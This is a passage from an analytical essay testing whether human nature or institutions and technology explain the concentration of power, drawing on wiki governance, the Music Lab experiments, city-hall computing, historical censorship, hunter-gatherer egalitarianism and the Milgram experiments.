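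On average, all three things happened. For each 2.7-fold increase in contributors (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), the odds of adding an administrator were 19 per cent lower. A 1 per cent increase in accounts went with 3 per cent more administrative edits by administrators and 5 per cent more reversals of experienced contributors' edits, after allowing for the total number of edits of each kind. Those two rates can hold only over small changes, because at the first rate, if the number of accounts doubled, administrators would make eight times as many administrative edits while the total stayed the same.

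The volunteers were unpaid and anybody could join, so salaries and restricted membership cannot explain these results. But a love of power may not explain them either. A wiki with six good administrators may not need a seventh, and an administrator who undoes an experienced user's edit may be defending a position or correcting a mistake. The software also let a wiki's founder choose the administrators, which would favour early members whatever their motives. Shaw and Hill note that some wikis were more democratic than others, but do not explain why.

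### Copying other people's choices

The evidence on copying is much cleaner, because it comes from a randomised experiment. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided them into eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting from zero, to see in effect how the same history would unfold eight times.

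Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who saw no counts. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and success became even more unequal. Different songs also won in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and fortieth in another. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere.

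A simple model shows how much copying can do by itself. Suppose 100 people each download one of two equally good songs. If each person tosses a coin, the chance that either song gets 70 or more downloads is less than one in 10,000. Now suppose that each person chooses a song with a probability of

(*d* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

where *d* is the number of people who have already chosen that song and *n* is the number who have chosen either. Every final result, from 0–100 to 100–0, is then equally likely, and the chance that one song gets 70 or more downloads rises to 62/101, or about 61 per cent. Nobody in the model is trying to make either song win. Real listeners also have their own tastes, so they copy less than this.

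*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment in which 12,207 people used a similar site, but the researchers reversed the songs' apparent popularity. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became popular over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered from appearing unpopular.

Network effects cannot explain the Music Lab results, because a song was no more useful to a listener when others had it. The results are therefore good evidence that copying makes success more unequal. A popular song has no power over anybody, but copying could also give one website or politician a large lead over equally good rivals. However, Salganik and colleagues recruited the same kind of people for every condition, and how unequal the results were depended on what the site displayed. Copying matters more when a company ranks songs or news by popularity than when it shuffles them.

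### Computers in American city halls

In the 1970s some people expected computers to give city managers more control, and others expected technicians to take over. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, tested these expectations in a large project that led to the book *Computers and politics* (1982), by James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer. Their own explanation, which they called reinforcement politics, was that the people who already ran a city usually controlled its computers too, and used them to strengthen their position.

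Two of the four, Kraemer and Dutton, gave detailed results for 42 cities in an earlier paper, *The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (1979). They used questionnaires, and their team also visited the cities and judged whose influence computers had changed. In about 80 per cent of the cities, influence had changed for at least one kind of official, though usually not by much. Planners and city managers each gained influence in about 27 per cent of cities, mayors in 19 per cent and department heads in 18 per cent. City councils gained influence in only 5 per cent and lost it in 20 per cent.

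No group of officials gained power from computers in every city. Computers tended to strengthen the mayor in cities with a strong elected mayor, and the city manager where the council hired a professional to run the city. In large cities, where departments were more independent, the planners and departments were more likely to gain. Kraemer and Dutton also cite Erik Hoffmann, who studied the Soviet Union and concluded that Communist leaders used computers to pursue the goals they already had.

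The choice of programs followed a similar pattern. Kraemer and Kling (1985), in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, surveyed more than 700 cities and counties, about 80 per cent of which replied, and classified the 264 kinds of program available to them. Programs that served residents without exerting much control over them, such as library programs, made up 19 per cent of those available but only about 12 per cent of those in use. Most of the programs in use supported internal administration.

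These findings show that incumbents often benefit from a new technology, but not that power always becomes more concentrated. Santa Monica, California, set up a network that residents could use in public places, homes and workplaces to get information, exchange messages and hold discussions with the city government. Kraemer and King (2003), in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform*, count this as reinforcement too, because the city already had a strong tradition of citizen participation. Reinforcement preserved a fairly decentralised arrangement in this case, as well as many centralised ones elsewhere.

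Kraemer and King also review research on middle managers that comes close to a change-of-control test. Middle managers in government who controlled decisions about computers tended to use the machines to increase their own numbers. Top managers tended to use them to reduce the number of middle managers, especially when money was short. Both groups apparently used similar machines to serve their own interests, but the effect on the organisation depended on which group had the authority.

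The evidence from the 42 cities has weaknesses. The researchers collected it in 1976 and had to infer earlier changes from interviews, and the cities were somewhat more computerised than average. Computers could also have effects other than reinforcement. Databases were associated with more autonomy for the plant managers Bloom and colleagues studied, even though headquarters had usually bought the software.

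### Inquisitors and authors

Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, thinks that people have reacted to new media in much the same way for five centuries. In Clearer Thinking's *Content moderation and its dis-content-moderators* (2022), she explains that learning to use a new medium takes effort, so the first to make that effort are often people the old media shut out. Luther's followers took up the pamphlet. In the twentieth century the mimeograph, a cheap duplicating machine, helped civil rights campaigners and gay and lesbian groups, but also the Ku Klux Klan. Other people then find the new voices frightening and call for censorship, and somebody often takes advantage of their fear. The Stationers' Company played on English fears of Catholic pamphlets to win powers that protected its profits.

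Palmer's best-known claim, reported in the University of Chicago's *Historian Ada Palmer traces censorship of radical ideas across centuries*, is that most censorship is self-censorship, and that authorities deliberately cultivate most of that self-censorship. Her main example is Galileo's trial in 1633. The trial was a disastrous way to silence Galileo, because it made him far more famous. But it frightened the French philosopher René Descartes into holding back a radical treatise he had just finished, and he later revised his ideas to make them more acceptable to the church.

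Palmer gave further examples in an interview with Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The Inquisition seldom tried to destroy every copy of a book. It usually burned one copy in a ceremony and kept others for reference. It let people keep an encyclopedia of animals by Conrad Gessner, a Protestant, but they had to cross out "learned and excellent" wherever Gessner used the words to praise another Protestant. Readers lost no information about animals, but the crossings-out reminded them of the Inquisition's authority.

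Palmer's "most" is a historian's judgement, because nobody can count the books that people decided not to write. Descartes's letters show that the trial frightened him, but not that the Inquisition held it for that purpose. People also avoid forbidden subjects for reasons other than fear. The students in Chen and Yang's Beijing study mostly ignored foreign news because they saw no point in reading it. The difference matters to the argument from human nature because frightened people may speak up soon after the threat ends, while uninterested people probably will not.

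Some of the censors Palmer describes helped the people they were supposed to suppress. In the 1740s Jesuits in Lisbon seized and destroyed almost the whole first edition of a book attacking Jesuit education, which the author had printed in Naples. One of the inquisitors responsible for destroying it kept a copy, decided he liked it and secretly printed a new edition within three months. Censors were educated people who often wrote books themselves, and Palmer thinks they became more lenient once enough people around them sympathised with an idea.

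People who want control also do not necessarily know what they need to control. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* describes a raid on an underground bookshop during the French Enlightenment. The inquisitors did not mind the works of Voltaire and Rousseau but were horrified by some technical treatises on the Trinity by Jansenists, members of a Catholic reform movement.

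### Who chooses which technology to build

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that powerful people strongly influence which technologies society develops. In one of their examples, from Bury St Edmunds in England, a clergyman called Herbert built a windmill in 1191. The local abbot owned the other mills and expected to lose customers to the windmill. He ordered his men to pull it down, and Herbert had it dismantled before they arrived.

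If people often reject alternatives that would have had different political effects, we cannot judge a technology's political tendency just by looking at the machines in use. The historian David Noble gave an example in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, American engineers had two main ways to automate machine tools. In one, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. In the other, engineers in an office wrote the instructions. Noble argued that managers chose the second partly because it took decisions away from machinists. Another reason was that aircraft manufacturers needed shapes that a machinist could not easily cut by hand.

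According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay, Acemoglu and Johnson tell a similar story about computers. Computing was decentralised in its early days, but from the 1970s companies put much of their effort into replacing workers and monitoring those who remained. Unions had become weaker, governments applied less pressure, and taxes encouraged automation. An American company pays about a fifth as much tax when it buys machines or software as when it hires people to do the same work.

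But the two economists do not think powerful people always get what they want. They attribute much of the rise in living standards since the early industrial age to workers and citizens who organised and demanded a share of the gains. Journalists and unions also helped bring about laws against American monopolies after the late nineteenth century. *Silicon Sovereigns* gives a more recent example, the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who wanted studios to use AI to help them rather than replace them. This part of the economists' book supports the case for institutions, because owners probably wanted low wages and obedient workers in both periods, and the results depended on whether anybody could oppose them.

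### People also resist being ruled

People dislike being ordered about, a motive just as common as ambition but usually left out of the argument from human nature. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm made the best-known case for its importance in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). Most nomadic hunter-gatherers whom anthropologists have studied had no chief who could give orders. Boehm thought they had ambitious men but kept them in check. In an earlier survey of 48 small societies, he had found people doing this through gossip, ridicule and disobedience. If that failed, they might move away, expel the bully or even kill him.

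Among the !Kung of southern Africa, for example, a successful hunter was supposed to play down his kill, and his companions complained that the animal was hardly worth carrying home. They told the anthropologist Richard Lee that they did this to stop young men from becoming proud and thinking of themselves as chiefs. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group dominated anyone who tried to dominate it. He also thought hunting weapons had helped, since a weak man with a spear could kill a strong one. This resembles Orwell's argument about rifles, on a much smaller scale.

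Boehm's evidence has limits. It depends on reports by anthropologists who were often studying something else, and in many of these societies men were more equal with one another than with women. Some hunter-gatherers had nobles and slaves, such as those on the Pacific coast of North America who lived in permanent villages and stored large quantities of salmon. Resistance seems to work best in small groups whose members know what everybody is doing, have little to hoard and can easily leave.

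Experiments on obedience also show people both deferring and resisting. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the strongest shock at the experimenter's instruction. In another, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Some participants later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, so the figures may exaggerate how far people will obey. But the difference between the two versions suggests that people can copy defiance as well as obedience.

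So the fourth premise, that most people go along with the result, is true only in some conditions. This also makes the argument harder to test. Its supporters can cite ambition and deference if a few people take control of a new medium, and resentment if others overthrow those few. Because the argument can explain either outcome afterwards, it does not predict which will happen. To make it useful, its supporters have to state in advance when people will resist, and the conditions they name will probably include laws, the size of groups and the technology available.

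### What a shared motive can explain

Motives that people share everywhere cannot by themselves explain why telephones spread so much further in Indiana than in Ontario, but a simple formula shows what they can explain:

*C* = *m* × *s*

Here *C* is the share of control that ends up with the largest organisation, *m* is the strength of people's ambition and deference, and *s* is the scope that institutions and technology give those motives. If *m* is 0.8 in two countries, but *s* is 0.25 in one and 0.75 in the other, the largest organisation will have 20 per cent of control in the first and 60 per cent in the second. The whole difference comes from *s*. But halving *m* in both countries would reduce the figures to 10 and 30 per cent.

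Which factor is larger therefore depends on what is being explained. Institutions and technology explain all of the difference in concentration of power between the two countries, while the motives help to explain why power is concentrated at all in either. Real motives do not combine with institutions so neatly, and they may vary somewhat between places, but anyone who says that human nature is the larger factor still needs to say which of the two they are explaining. In Germany, for example, ambition helps to explain why both Weimar ministers and the Nazis wanted the transmitters, but it does not explain the opposite effects on the Nazi vote that Adena and colleagues found.

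Similar outcomes are not always evidence for human nature, because economies of scale, or the competition between states that Dafoe describes, could also produce them. The case is stronger when a motive explains something that costs and competition do not. Marlinspike's claim that people do not want to run their own servers may be an example, because it identifies a particular motive and implies that people will avoid running servers even when the software is free.

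A sceptic could still ask whether human nature explains anything more once we know enough about institutions. Agre (2002) proposed an "amplification model" of the internet's role in politics, in which people use technology to pursue goals that their institutions have already organised. On this view, a city manager uses computers to monitor departments because that is the manager's job. A printer in Basel published Luther because printers had to sell books. We can explain both without assuming a general love of power or money.

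The best reply is that institutions depend on people to keep them working, and we cannot tell from the rules alone which ones will last. Suppose a club holds a yearly election for treasurer in which any member may stand. If everybody enjoyed meetings and disliked holding office, the post would change hands often. In most clubs, attendance falls after a few years and the same treasurer stands unopposed, although nobody has changed the rules. Anyone expecting this could limit treasurers to two terms or choose them by lot. James Madison reasoned similarly in 1788 when he defended the American constitution's division of powers, writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition."

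Human nature can therefore help explain why institutions fail in similar ways, and which safeguards they are likely to need. The early unions had strict rules to control their delegates, but dropped many of those rules as the work became harder. DAOs let every token holder vote, but few do. These examples support the reply only because the motive is specific. The claim that "fewer members will take part as the work gets harder, so early leaders will stay in office" could turn out to be false, whereas "people want power" is compatible with almost anything. Shaw and Hill could test Michels's law because they turned it into predictions of the first kind.

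People with these motives also write the rules and decide whether to change them, so human nature influences institutions as well as working through them. Experience of an institution in turn affects what people expect and will put up with. Members of the printers' union were used to seeing officers lose elections, which probably made it easier for them to vote against later officers.

The reply is weaker if a technology removes people from the process. Palmer points out that software can now find and delete every instance of a phrase, which no inquisition could do. The inquisitor in Lisbon saved a book because he read it and liked it, but a program that only searches for forbidden phrases would delete the book without anybody reading it.
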